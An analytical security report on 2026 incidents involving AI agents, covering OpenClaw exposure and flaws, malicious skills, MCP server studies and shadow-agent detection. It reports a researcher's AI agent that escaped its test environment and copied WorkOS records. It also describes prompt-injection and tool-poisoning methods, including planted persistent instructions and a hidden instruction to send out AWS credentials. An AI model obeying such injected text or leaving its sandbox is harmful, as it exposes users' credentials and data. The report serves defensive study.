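In the autumn, attackers went after the keys companies use to pay for AI models. The hosting company Northflank told customers on 30 October to assume that attackers had decrypted all their environment variables, and users reported unauthorised use of their AI API keys, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026). Two days later Trigger.dev, a platform for running background tasks, disclosed that an attacker had accessed some customers' environment variables, but *Security Disclosure* (Allam, 2026) does not specify what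 the attacker did with them.

*AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) uses the term "LLM-jacking" for stealing AI access tokens to run models on someone else's account. A stolen model key mainly costs its owner money, while a stolen agent token can give access to the owner's mail or customer records.

The third company in that headline is WorkOS, whose *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) attributes the breach to a security researcher's AI agent that had escaped its test environment. The agent found an internal sales tool that WorkOS had left open to the internet, got in with a predictable credential meant for software development, and copied records in bulk. It did not steal another agent's access. The researcher later confirmed deleting the data.

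Attackers also use AI deliberately. *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a ten-day campaign that the victims mostly paid for. This suggests that stealing AI access and using AI to attack can overlap, with attackers using stolen AI keys to run their next attacks at the victims' expense.

| Incident | What the intruder used | Was it an AI agent's access? |
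|---|---|---|
| Drift, August 2025 | OAuth tokens for a chat agent's integrations | Yes |
| Context.ai and Vercel, spring 2026 | OAuth token a user had granted to an agent suite | Yes |
| Klue, June 2026 | OAuth tokens for a market intelligence platform | No, though the method was the same |
| Northflank, October 2026 | Customers' AI API keys | No, the keys gave access to models |
| WorkOS, October 2026 | A weak credential on an exposed tool | No, an agent was the intruder |

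Counting all five incidents as breaches of AI agents would exaggerate how often thieves steal agents' access. But Klue's customers were exposed in the same way as Drift's, so including only the first two would understate the danger of standing tokens.

### Personal agents on work accounts

The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) predicts that employees will routinely connect personal assistants to their work accounts, much as they would any other application. The Vercel employee's sign-up was an early example. One click on an approval screen can give the assistant access to a work account with Google, Microsoft or Slack, and nobody else has to agree if the company lets staff approve outside applications.

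Companies can require an administrator's approval instead. Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad permissions, so a stricter setting would probably have blocked that attack. The Hacker News article, which promotes identity controls as the answer, argues that blocking personal agents will not work because employees will connect them anyway. Employees can avoid the approval requirement by using agents that sign in through their own browser with a saved password, use a long-lived API key the employee creates, or run on the employee's laptop and reach whatever the laptop can.

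OAuth is the easiest of these routes to supervise, even though both thefts involved it. A grant identifies the application that holds it, and an administrator can revoke it without disabling the employee's account. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's application so that other companies could check whether their staff had approved it. An agent that signs in with an employee's saved password appears in the application as that employee. Giving agents their own identities, as Microsoft's Agent 365 aims to do, would distinguish them from employees, but only for agents that the company knows about.

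## OpenClaw: personal agents reachable from the internet

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that people install on their own computers or rented servers and message through apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, then renamed it OpenClaw by the end of that week. By May it was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub.

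Salesloft kept the tokens of hundreds of customers in one place, whereas each OpenClaw user keeps their own credentials on the machine that runs the agent. OpenClaw users' security therefore depends largely on how they set up the agent.

### What OpenClaw holds, and how it ends up online

OpenClaw can answer email, manage a calendar, edit files, use a web browser and run commands. It can also start work at set times without a new message. It needs a key for an AI model and credentials for each connected service. According to CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent*, OpenClaw stores its settings and past interactions on the machine, and users often give it access to their files and terminal, sometimes with full administrator rights.

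Messages reach the agent through a program called the gateway, which also serves a browser-based control panel. By default the gateway listens on port 18789, one of the numbered channels on which a computer accepts connections. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* warns that anyone with the gateway's shared token or password can use its web interface with full operator access.

The gateway's bind mode setting determines where it accepts connections from. In loopback mode, only programs on the same machine can connect. In LAN mode, the gateway listens on every network interface, so if it runs on a rented server with a public address, it can usually be reached from anywhere on the internet.

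In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz, a researcher at the security ratings company Bitsight, describes how people got from the first mode to the second. He found that many users rented a cheap cloud server to reach their assistant from anywhere. When they switched to LAN mode, they got an error message because the control panel refused remote connections over unencrypted HTTP. Some turned off the check by changing a setting named in the error message. They still needed a token or password, but OpenClaw then accepted one as short as the letter "a".

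Others put a reverse proxy, a program that forwards web requests, on the same server. Every request then appeared to come from the gateway's own machine, so the gateway could accept it without a password. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, describes how a security researcher used such an opening on 25 January. The researcher found hundreds of exposed control panels, read the credentials for connected applications from OpenClaw's configuration file, and gained full control of the container the agent ran in by typing requests into the agent's chat.

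### The default binding

OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway* gives loopback as the default on regular hosts, and Censys described the same default in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reported in February, from research by the security ratings company SecurityScorecard, that OpenClaw listens on all network interfaces by default, which is wrong for an ordinary installation.

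Containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, are an exception. A gateway in a container now listens on all interfaces by default, but it won't start that way unless the user has configured authentication. In September 2026, OpenClaw still documented loopback as the default for containers too. Because loopback left the gateway unreachable from outside the container, OpenClaw advised users of the container software Docker to share the host's network or listen on all interfaces. If users received similar advice in February, it could explain what SecurityScorecard saw.

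### Why the counts differ so much

Companies that scan the internet send requests to public addresses and check the replies for signs of a particular program, which they call fingerprints. Censys used the simplest fingerprint for OpenClaw, the title of its control panel. In *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), the security company Hunt.io tried several fingerprints on one set of scan data. Cruz's team scanned the default port every day for almost two weeks.

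The larger figures are harder to check. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported SecurityScorecard's first count, and *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* reported a much higher one from the same company that month. *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a way to classify agents, repeats another source's figure of about half a million. The highest figure is in fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, which also promotes a product for deploying agents securely. The newest is a Censys count that ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI* (2026) summarises from an Axios article.

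| Count reported by | Period in 2026 | Instances | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Panels with either of two older titles |
| *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | Early February | 17,590 | Panels with any of three titles, on any port |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Distinct instances over the period, default port only |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Early February | 40,214 | Instances on 28,663 addresses |
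| *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances* | February | Over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard's later total |
| *ASTELD* | Late March | About 500,000 | Instances reported as internet-facing |
| fanweixiao | Undated | 605,904 | Instances on a public list |
| ClawBeat | October | Over 54,000 | Control panels found by Censys |

The number of instances found depends heavily on the choice of fingerprint. Censys searched for the page titles "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control" but not "OpenClaw Control", which had only just appeared, so it missed the newest installations. Hunt.io's count fell from 17,590 to 8,260 when it matched the technical headers of each reply and searched only OpenClaw's default ports. The port restriction explains almost all of that drop, because more than half of the instances Hunt.io found by title ran on other ports. Matching the exact page text on the default ports found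 only 6,801, because that method recognises only the versions whose text the researchers already have.

Cruz's figure is cumulative, so a server that ran for one afternoon counts as much as one that stayed online throughout the period. A cloud server that restarts with a new address can be counted twice. A server that answers on several ports can also be counted more than once. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 instances sat on 28,663 addresses, or about 1.4 per address. Scans may also count decoy panels run by security researchers as real ones.

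Other installations are missing from every count. Censys notes that many operators reportedly reach their agent through a Cloudflare tunnel, which hides the server from a direct scan.

Censys' two figures are probably the best guide to the trend because they come from one company and both refer to control panels. Exposure appears to have grown about two and a half times between January and October, though Censys may have changed its search between the two counts. The half-million figures could be cumulative totals or come from a looser fingerprint. No method has been published for them, so there is little reason to prefer them to a Censys count a tenth as large.

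Most of these installations seem deliberate. Hunt.io looked up 2,500 of the addresses and found that 98.6% belonged to hosting and cloud companies, while only 20 belonged to ordinary internet providers. Cruz traced some instances to healthcare, finance and government, where an exposed agent may have access to an employer's systems.

### Reachable, vulnerable and exploited

A scanner that detects the control panel's title has only found a login page. Censys reported that most of the instances it found still required a token to view or use. Some older versions could run without authentication. The project removed that mode in its first release as OpenClaw, but Cruz found people still installing Moltbot afterward.

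Estimates of how many instances are vulnerable also vary. Infosecurity Magazine and SiliconANGLE both cited a figure of 63% from SecurityScorecard, but SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gave 35.4%. The company counted 12,812 instances on which attackers could run their own code, or 32% of the 40,214. Some flaws can be exploited only with the owner's unwitting help, so even an accurate count of vulnerable instances would not measure how many an attacker could take over just by connecting.

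CVE-2026-25253, the best-known flaw in OpenClaw, is one of these. Hunt.io described it as an unprotected address on the gateway from which anyone could download the stored keys, and counted all its 17,500 or so instances as vulnerable. The project's advisory, republished in GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), describes a different flaw, in which the control panel accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, connected there without asking, and sent the user's stored token. An attacker could make a link pointing to their own server, collect the token when the user clicked, and use it to change the agent's settings and run commands on the user's machine.

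NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), the US government's record, matches the advisory and does not mention an unprotected download. Hunt.io also described Clawdbot, Moltbot and OpenClaw as competing forks, but they were successive names for one project. Its account of the software is therefore unreliable, though its scan data is useful.

The attack works even if the gateway accepts only local connections, because the victim's own browser makes the connection. Exposure counts therefore don't measure the risk from this flaw. The attack required someone to open a malicious link, and it could reach a laptop that no scanner can see. The project released a fix on 30 January, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026).

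A web page can also attack the agent without stealing a token. MITRE describes a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer in which a page imitated the markers OpenClaw uses to structure the model's input. The agent ran a script that planted instructions in the prompts for its future sessions. From then on, the researchers could send it new commands from a remote server.

### Four agents, sixteen attacks

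In May 2026, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* compared OpenClaw with three alternatives. IronClaw is a rewrite designed for security that runs many of its tools in sandboxes. Nanobot has a deliberately small core of fewer than 6,000 lines of code. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs OpenClaw itself inside a locked-down container.

The researchers gave each agent its own virtual machine and reset it to the same state before every test. They monitored the operating system to see whether an attack had changed a file or sent data, since the agent's own reply might be wrong. The attacker was either the author of a malicious skill (an add-on that the agent installs) or another person with permission to message the agent. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

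| Attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands hidden in files; skills that download more code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Reading or changing data of other users and skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Getting at the agent's code, settings, prompt or passwords | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Messaging strangers; fetching any web address | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
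| Tampering with logs and audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| All attacks that applied | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxing worked best, blocking 13 of 15 attempts on the three alternatives' code, settings, prompts and passwords. Small mistakes let an attacker change IronClaw's configuration and exposed NemoClaw's standing instructions. Neither OpenClaw nor Nanobot uses a sandbox by default. The researchers turned Nanobot's on, as its documentation recommends, so a typical Nanobot user may be less safe than the table suggests.

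IronClaw's total is low partly because it lacks the features that four of the attacks target. More than half of the remaining attacks succeeded against it. NemoClaw was the only agent to block requests to arbitrary web addresses, because it filters network traffic outside the agent.

Two of the attacks succeeded against all four agents. In one, a user told the agent a secret and another user obtained it by asking, because the agents gave the same model access to different users' data. In the other, someone instructed the agent to message a third person who had never contacted it, and the agent did so because nothing outside the model checked who it was writing to.

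OpenClaw's developers regard part of this as intended. OpenClaw's *Security* assumes one trust boundary per gateway, so people who do not trust each other are supposed to run separate gateways. It also confirms that agents with the messaging tool can write across conversations and chat services by default, and points to settings that restrict this. That default is reasonable for one person's assistant but risky in an office where several colleagues share an agent.

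The choice of model mattered more for OpenClaw than the paper's conclusion suggests. The main tests used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. When the researchers repeated them with GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw succeeded, and it no longer sent the unwanted message. GPT-5.5 also redacted the secret when the second user asked IronClaw for it, but six of the seven attacks that had worked on IronClaw before still worked. The researchers did not rework their OpenClaw prompts for each new model, and a simple injection overcame Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal to reveal the secret on IronClaw. A better model reduces the risk, but an attacker who adapts could get some of the blocked attacks to work again.

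The study excluded attacks on the web control panel, so its results can't be used to estimate how many of the exposed gateways an outsider could enter.

### Skills from strangers

A skill is a package containing a file of plain-language instructions, often with scripts. The agent loads the skill when a task seems to match and runs the scripts with the agent's own permissions. Users approve a skill as a whole, usually without reading it. In December 2025, researchers at the security company Cato showed the danger with a skill presented as a tool for making animated GIFs that could silently download and run ransomware.

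*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was the first large study of such packages. In December 2025 the researchers collected 42,447 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two marketplaces that did not require a security review. Neither is OpenClaw's own marketplace, ClawHub, but the skills follow a format that many agents share. Removing duplicates, very short files, deleted projects and skills not in English left 31,132. A scanner that combined fixed rules with a language model's judgement flagged 26.1% of these as having at least one vulnerability. The most common kinds were ways of sending data out (13.3%) and of gaining extra privileges (11.8%).

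The study defines "vulnerability" broadly, to include malicious code, careless code, and risky habits such as asking for more file access than the task needs. The scanner flagged 67.4% of the security-testing tools in a smaller sample, some presumably for functions that security testing requires. About 1,600 skills, or 5.2% of the total, contained patterns that the researchers think strongly suggest malice, such as hidden instructions or code that collects passwords. But the scanner assigned severity by pattern, and nobody established the intent behind each skill.

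The scanner's false alarms and missed problems roughly cancel out. On a set of skills labelled by hand, 86.7% of its flags were correct and it found 82.5% of the real problems. If those rates hold for the whole collection, about 7,000 of its 8,126 flags were right and it missed about 1,500 more, so around 27% of the skills have real problems. The hand-labelled set had only 200 skills, so this estimate is rough. The team also couldn't examine 7,353 skills that their authors or hosts had deleted, and a higher proportion of these may have been malicious.

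*Context Matters* (2026) reports that marketplaces' own automatic scanners marked 46.8% of skills on ClawHub as suspicious, compared with 6% on its rival SkillsDirectory. The gap may reflect differences between the scanners more than differences between the skills. A few prolific publishers can also shift a marketplace's rate. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) examined a sample of 6,309 listings, 266 of which came from one publisher.

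VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026. In *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported more in June, including two that steal information from Macs. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), a follow-up to the 31,132-skill study checked the behaviour of 98,380 skills and identified two types of attacker, one that steals data and one that takes control of the agent. A skill's popularity is a poor guide to its safety. In a demonstration that MITRE describes, researchers exploited weaknesses in OpenClaw's skill registry to make a poisoned skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

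### What the project has fixed

OpenClaw received 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026). The gateway accounted for 121 of them, including seven critical advisories. The high total partly reflects how many researchers were looking, and 73 of the advisories came from a single coordinated audit.

Several of the mistakes behind the early exposure are now harder to make. The setup process creates a token by default, and the gateway rejects blank tokens and placeholders copied from published examples. A security check warns about tokens shorter than 24 characters. The gateway also rejects requests from a proxy on the same machine unless the user has configured it, which closes the route that let strangers in without a password. The option to run without authentication has returned, but it is meant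 only for trusted local use, and a gateway set to listen beyond the local machine will not start without authentication.

Other repairs took more than one attempt. In April, GitLab's advisory *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) described how a model under an attacker's influence could change protected settings, including those for the sandbox and authentication. OpenClaw relied on an incomplete, hand-written list of settings that the model must not change. In May, GitLab's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) explained that the software had gained new settings faster than anyone had added them to the list. A list of permitted changes would be safer because the model could not change a new setting until someone had approved it.

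The security firm Trail of Bits later audited the project and confirmed 24 flaws, two of them high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The project fixed all those it could act on. A recurring problem was that an agent could continue a long task after someone had withdrawn its permission. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) reports that version 2.0, released in August, stores credentials unencrypted and leaves its sandbox for untrusted code off by default. Sandboxing had been the most effective protection in the four-agent comparison.

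### Evidence of real break-ins

Attackers look for exposed gateways. Cruz quotes the operator of a decoy on port 18789 who saw the first probes within minutes. Some visitors ignored the AI model and sent commands straight to the gateway, using functions that exist in OpenClaw's code. Other decoys have attracted less activity. The SANS Internet Storm Center logged 52 searches for OpenClaw and other AI tools in about five weeks from March. On one day in June, James Brine's *OpenClaw Dashboard (Global)* (2026) recorded 25 events on imitation control panels, 24 of them probes of the kind any web server receives.

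There is less evidence that attackers have taken over real gateways. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breach activity, but that activity could have involved other software on the server or a previous customer with the same address. A May 2026 copy of OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) shows that the flaw was not in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and puts the estimated chance of exploitation below 1%. MITRE classes most of the techniques it studied as "demonstrated" and only a few as "realized", including attacks through the software supply chain, such as malicious skills.

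Neither fact rules out unnoticed or unreported thefts. Someone who reads a configuration file through an open control panel may leave no trace the owner would notice, and most owners are individuals with no duty to report a breach. Malicious skills are still the better-documented danger, and an internet scan cannot find them. An employee's laptop that accepts only local connections would be missing from every count in the table, but its agent could still run a skill written by a stranger, with access to the company's files.

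## Public MCP servers: what two measurement studies found

A remote MCP server runs on the internet and offers its tools to any agent that connects to it. A shop might run one so that customers' agents can search its catalogue, or a company so that its staff's agents can look up client records. An OpenClaw control panel serves one owner, but many MCP servers have to accept connections from strangers, so finding one on the internet doesn't mean its owner made a mistake. What a stranger can do with the server matters more, and two studies from 2026 tried to measure that.

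### How a server lists and runs its tools

An agent's software gets a list of a server's tools with a *tools/list* request and runs one of them with *tools/call*. In an example from Model Context Protocol, the server lists a single weather tool, and calling it with "New York" as the location returns a line of text with the temperature and conditions.

Since the model reads whatever the server sends, a weather server could return a forecast followed by an instruction to forward the user's latest emails. In tool-description poisoning, the attacker puts the instruction in a tool's description instead. The model reads the description as soon as the software loads the tool list, even if it never calls the tool. The attacker might write that the tool works only if the model first reads a password file and includes the contents in its request.

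A server can also show a harmless description while the user decides whether to trust the server, then change the description afterwards. Researchers call this a rug pull. The protocol lets servers change their tool lists. Servers can label a tool as read-only, but agents' software must treat such labels as untrusted hints by default (Model Context Protocol, March 2026). Model Context Protocol also advises that software check a tool's results before passing them to the model.

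### The July 2026 scans

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026), an independent security researcher, tested live servers by calling their tools. He gathered candidate addresses from eleven sources: a public log of website certificates; the code and package sites GitHub, Hugging Face, npm and PyPI; the MCP directories Smithery, glama.ai and pulsemcp.com; and the internet scanners Censys, FOFA and Shodan. His software sent each address the opening message of an MCP session and confirmed it as a server if it replied correctly.

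| Scan | Candidates | Confirmed servers | Share confirmed | Rated critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Not recorded | 72 | – | Not recorded |
| 18 July | 3,485 | 140 | 4% | 17 |
| 21 July | 3,948 | 464 | 12% | 41 |
| 24 July | 4,110 | 296 | 7% | 35 |

The four scans confirmed 640 different servers, and Padilla ran his full set of tests on 414 of them. The others rejected his requests, sent malformed replies or had gone offline. Some tests only read the tool list, while others sent hostile input, such as a database command in a search field. He checked the stronger findings by hand and reported 68 vulnerabilities to the servers' maintainers, giving them 90 days before publication. He had published 19 of the vulnerabilities when he wrote the paper.

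One of these was in a document search server that passed the user's search text straight to its database. Padilla added an always-true condition to the search text, and the reply grew much larger, which is good evidence that the database executed what he typed. Another server had a tool that fetched any web address, including the internal address where Amazon's cloud gives out credentials. That request took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a harmless one. Padilla concluded that the server could reach the credentials, but a connection that timed out would cause a similar delay. Both maintainers fixed their servers.

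If each of the 68 vulnerabilities was on a different server, 16% of the 414 tested servers had one. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* estimates that between 3.1% and 8.6% of more than 19,000 MCP code repositories contain exploitable vulnerabilities. Padilla's rate could be higher because he tested running servers, or because the servers he tested were unusual.

Padilla also flagged 47 servers for tool poisoning, though they may not all have been attacking agents. He flagged servers that had suspicious phrases in their descriptions, changed their tool lists during a session without notice (a "rug pull"), or repeated a fake tool definition he had sent them. A developer updating a tool could trigger the second test, and a tool that echoes its input could trigger the third. The second test could also miss a changed description, because it compared only the tools' names and input formats. Padilla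 has not yet measured how often each test raises a false alarm.

### What the headline figures count

Of the 414 tested servers, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth, including some that require a fixed token or an API key. Padilla excluded servers that answered his first message with an authentication error, so many of the best-protected servers never entered the sample. In the 21 July scan, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone use their tools without a credential. The 23% figure is more informative for a company worried about strangers calling its tools.

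Some of these servers do not need a login. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 388 services offering news and 69 named simply "weather", and most of these presumably give everyone the same public information. Requiring a login would help protect the servers from visitors, but would not protect the visitors' agents from a poisoned description.

Padilla reports that the 640 confirmed servers exposed 687 tools that could run commands without authentication. Anyone who can reach such a tool can control the machine behind it without exploiting a flaw. But he identified these tools from their names, descriptions and inputs, and sent nothing beyond harmless test commands. The number is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his paper. He describes the critical servers as those with unauthenticated command execution, and he never found more than 41 in one scan. If those 41 held all 687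 tools, they would average about 17 each, whereas Censys found an average of 6.5 per service when counting tools and other capabilities of any kind.

Padilla's figure of 687 matches one Censys had already published for something else, the number of services in its own scan that offered some form of system control. That scan covered 12,520 services, nearly 20 times as many as Padilla confirmed, and only about 90 had tools with names like "run_command". The match may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to rely on Padilla's figure until someone repeats the count.

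His sample is also small. Censys had more than 21,000 MCP servers in its data on 6 May, and Padilla confirmed about 3% as many and tested about 2%. He found them largely through directories, code sites and searches for "mcp" in server names, so they are a weaker basis for estimates than a random 2% would be. The 21,000 is a rough total, because Censys had started scanning only on 24 April and its count was still rising quickly as the scanners caught up.

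### Does turnover mean nobody reviewed the servers?

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) did not answer as MCP servers three days later. He suggests that many of them were temporary previews, test runs or programs on laptops that had lost their connection. He also takes the disappearances as a sign that developers deploy servers quickly and without security review. Quick deployment is plausible, but a scan can't establish whether anyone reviewed a server. A developer might use a template that the security team approved to create a server for one automated test, then delete it an hour later.

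The 41.6% may also be too high. The last scan found only 25 new servers against 193 missing, even though the list of candidates had grown by 4%. If servers were constantly coming and going, those two numbers should have been roughly equal. Either the population shrank by more than a third in three days, or the scan failed to reach many servers that were still running. The second seems more likely, because the share of candidates confirmed had also tripled between the two previous scans.

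Critical servers were less likely to disappear, with only nine of the 41 missing on 24 July. Padilla points out that a missing server has not necessarily been fixed, since the same vulnerable code may return at a different address.

### The May 2026 study of logins

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a much larger sample. Of 28,715 candidates found through FOFA and Shodan, 7,973 responded as live MCP servers. Two researchers checked 100 of the 7,973 by hand and found one false positive.

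The tools on 3,233 of the servers (40.55%) had no authentication. Another 2,312 (29%) used a fixed token or API key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. In a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, which the owner had left open by mistake. Anyone who connected could read more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

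The rest of the study covers flaws in the OAuth logins. A developer normally registers an application with each service by hand and specifies a return address, where the service sends the result of a login. Manual registration is impractical when many agents might connect to one server, so 1,118 of the OAuth servers advertised dynamic client registration, which lets software register itself. The researchers tested only servers of this kind. After they removed duplicates, broken servers and 316 that companies had restricted to their own users, 119 remained.

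Every one of the 119 had at least one confirmed flaw. The researchers describe nine types.

| Flaw | Servers, of 119 |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register software with any return address | 114 |
| The server does not insist on PKCE, a one-time secret that ties a login to the software that started it | 81 |
| The approval page does not show the return address | 72 |
| The server accepts a return address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
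| The server accepts software that never registered | 12 |
| The server requires PKCE for its own login but omits it when logging in to an outside service | 12 |
| An attacker can edit a return address stored inside another field | 7 |
| A login code works more than once | 6 |
| The value that should block forged login requests is missing or predictable | 3 |

These add up to 335, slightly more than the total of 325 that Zhou and colleagues report.

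To exploit the most common flaw, an attacker registers software with a return address on the attacker's server, then sends the victim a link to the genuine login page. If the victim signs in and approves the request, the service sends a login code to the attacker, who exchanges it for an access token and takes over the victim's session with the MCP server. PKCE does not prevent this, because the attacker started the login and holds the one-time secret. The damage can extend beyond the MCP server, since 81 of the 119 servers connect to an outside service on the user's behalf.

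The victim has to click the link and approve the request, and the researchers did not take over any real accounts. The 119 servers are only 5% of the OAuth servers they found. Because all 119 allow software to register itself, the study doesn't measure how common login flaws are on servers that require manual registration. Those servers can't have the most common flaw.

The team reported the confirmed flaws that had practical consequences to the vendors and received nine CVE identifiers. Seven were for the open-registration flaw.

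### Where the two studies differ

Zhou and colleagues found that about 70% of servers lacked OAuth, while Padilla put the share at 91.8%. The lower figure is probably more accurate, because Zhou and colleagues' sample was 19 times larger and Padilla's method excluded many servers that enforce a login.

But the May study found a higher share of servers with no authentication, 41% compared with 23% in Padilla's 21 July scan. Padilla counted a server as open only if a stranger could call a tool. Some servers let anyone read the list of tools but require a key to use one, and the May study may have counted some of these as open. Both figures include demonstrations and public services, so neither shows how many servers put sensitive data at risk.

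The studies also tested different parts of a server. A server with a flawless login could still have Padilla's database vulnerability, although fewer people could exploit it.

### What the specification requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, so a server that requires no credentials still complies with it. The project's page on tools requires servers to "implement proper access controls", but doesn't specify what is proper for a server that offers public data.

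Servers that do use OAuth must indicate where agents' software should log in, check every token, reject tokens issued for a different server, and never pass such tokens on. According to Zhou and colleagues, the first version of the protocol, in November 2024, had no authentication requirements for remote servers, and the protocol added OAuth in March 2025.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists several login changes in the July 2026 version. Software must now store the credentials from each login service separately and never use them with another. The project also deprecated dynamic client registration, the feature behind the most common flaw in the May study. Under the preferred replacement, software identifies itself with a web address that hosts a description of it, including its permitted return addresses. An attacker can still publish such a description, but only at an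 address the attacker controls, so the victim may notice the attack if the approval page displays the address.

This will take time to help because servers may keep the old method for compatibility, and the project allows at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. In late April, 89.4% of the services in Censys' scan reported the March 2025 version of the protocol, although two newer versions were available. Some may have matched the version the scanner requested. None of the login changes addresses poisoned tool descriptions.

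### What turnover means for a weekly inventory

If a security team scanned for MCP servers every Monday, and 41.6% of them disappeared every three days at a constant rate, about 29% would still be running a week later (0.584^(7/3)), leaving 71% of the team's list out of date. The real share of outdated entries is probably lower. Short-lived servers disappear first, so losses should slow over the week. Padilla's last scan also probably missed some servers, and a company's own production servers should change less often than a public collection full of tests.

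Servers that start and stop between scans are a bigger problem than out-of-date entries. A server that runs for two days has a 2 in 7 chance of being online during a weekly scan. A database password stolen from it would keep working after the server had gone. A weekly scan would be more likely to catch the most dangerous servers if they are as persistent as Padilla's results suggest.

Even if a server stays online, its owner can rewrite a tool's description at any time after the scan. An inventory that records only the server's name and address would still show it as approved. The name is also a poor identifier, because the protocol does not guarantee that it is unique. Keeping a fingerprint of the whole tool list, including the descriptions, and checking it whenever an agent connects would reveal such changes.

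Scanners need updating too. Both studies recognised servers by their reply to an opening handshake, which the July 2026 version of MCP removed. Servers must now answer a different request, *server/discover*. A scanner that sends only the old handshake will miss an upgraded server unless that server also supports an older version.

A company can also record servers as its agents use them. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that each web request must now state the operation and the tool's name in its headers, so a company's proxy can log calls without reading the rest of the message. This log would include a server that existed for only an hour, if an agent reached it through the proxy. It would miss a server that only outsiders used, which an internet scan might find. Neither method would find an MCP server that an agent starts on an employee's laptop, because requests to it never leave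 the machine.

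## Finding unapproved agents on company computers

In September 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that an unnamed Fortune 500 customer had 18,000 AI agents on its endpoints (laptops, desktops and servers) but had approved only 300. The customer had turned on CrowdStrike's agent discovery in August. Michael Sentonas, CrowdStrike's president, opened his keynote at the company's Fal.Con conference with the two numbers (Columbus, 2026, *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running*).

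A shadow agent is an AI agent that runs in an organisation without the organisation's approval or knowledge. Internet scans miss most of those on employees' laptops, but security software on the laptops can often find them.

### What Falcon Guardian observes

Sentonas was introducing Falcon Guardian, which finds and monitors agents and can block them. It relies on the Falcon sensor, which CrowdStrike's customers already run on their machines to detect intruders. CrowdStrike (2026) promises an inventory of "every running and dormant agent" on Windows and macOS, showing who deployed each one and its security status.

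According to CrowdStrike's product page, the sensor records the processes an agent starts and the files it opens, and network inspection on the same machine examines the agent's traffic with AI services. Guardian also uses hooks, which are points inside an agent where other software can check a step. Hooks work only in supported agents such as Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenCode and Cursor. For these agents, an investigator can follow the chain from the user's request to the command that ran. For agents without hooks, Guardian has to rely on the sensor and the network traffic.

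In a demonstration at the conference, Claude Code followed a link to a GitHub discussion containing a hidden instruction to load a skill and send out the engineer's AWS credentials. The sensor blocked the transfer, and a search then found 12 agents that had used the same skill. In another demonstration, a plugin set up an MCP server on the laptop that stole credentials whenever the agent called a tool. Nobody had manipulated the model, so a filter that only read prompts would have missed the theft. CrowdStrike staged both attacks, so they are evidence that the sensor can stop such thefts, but not of how often it would.

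SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026) traces Guardian to an earlier product that CrowdStrike released in December 2025 and extended with shadow AI discovery in March. The main addition in September was enforcement. SiliconANGLE's *The AI edge that helps defenders is helping attackers just as much* (2026) reported that Guardian became generally available at the conference, where SiliconANGLE's video arm was a paid media partner.

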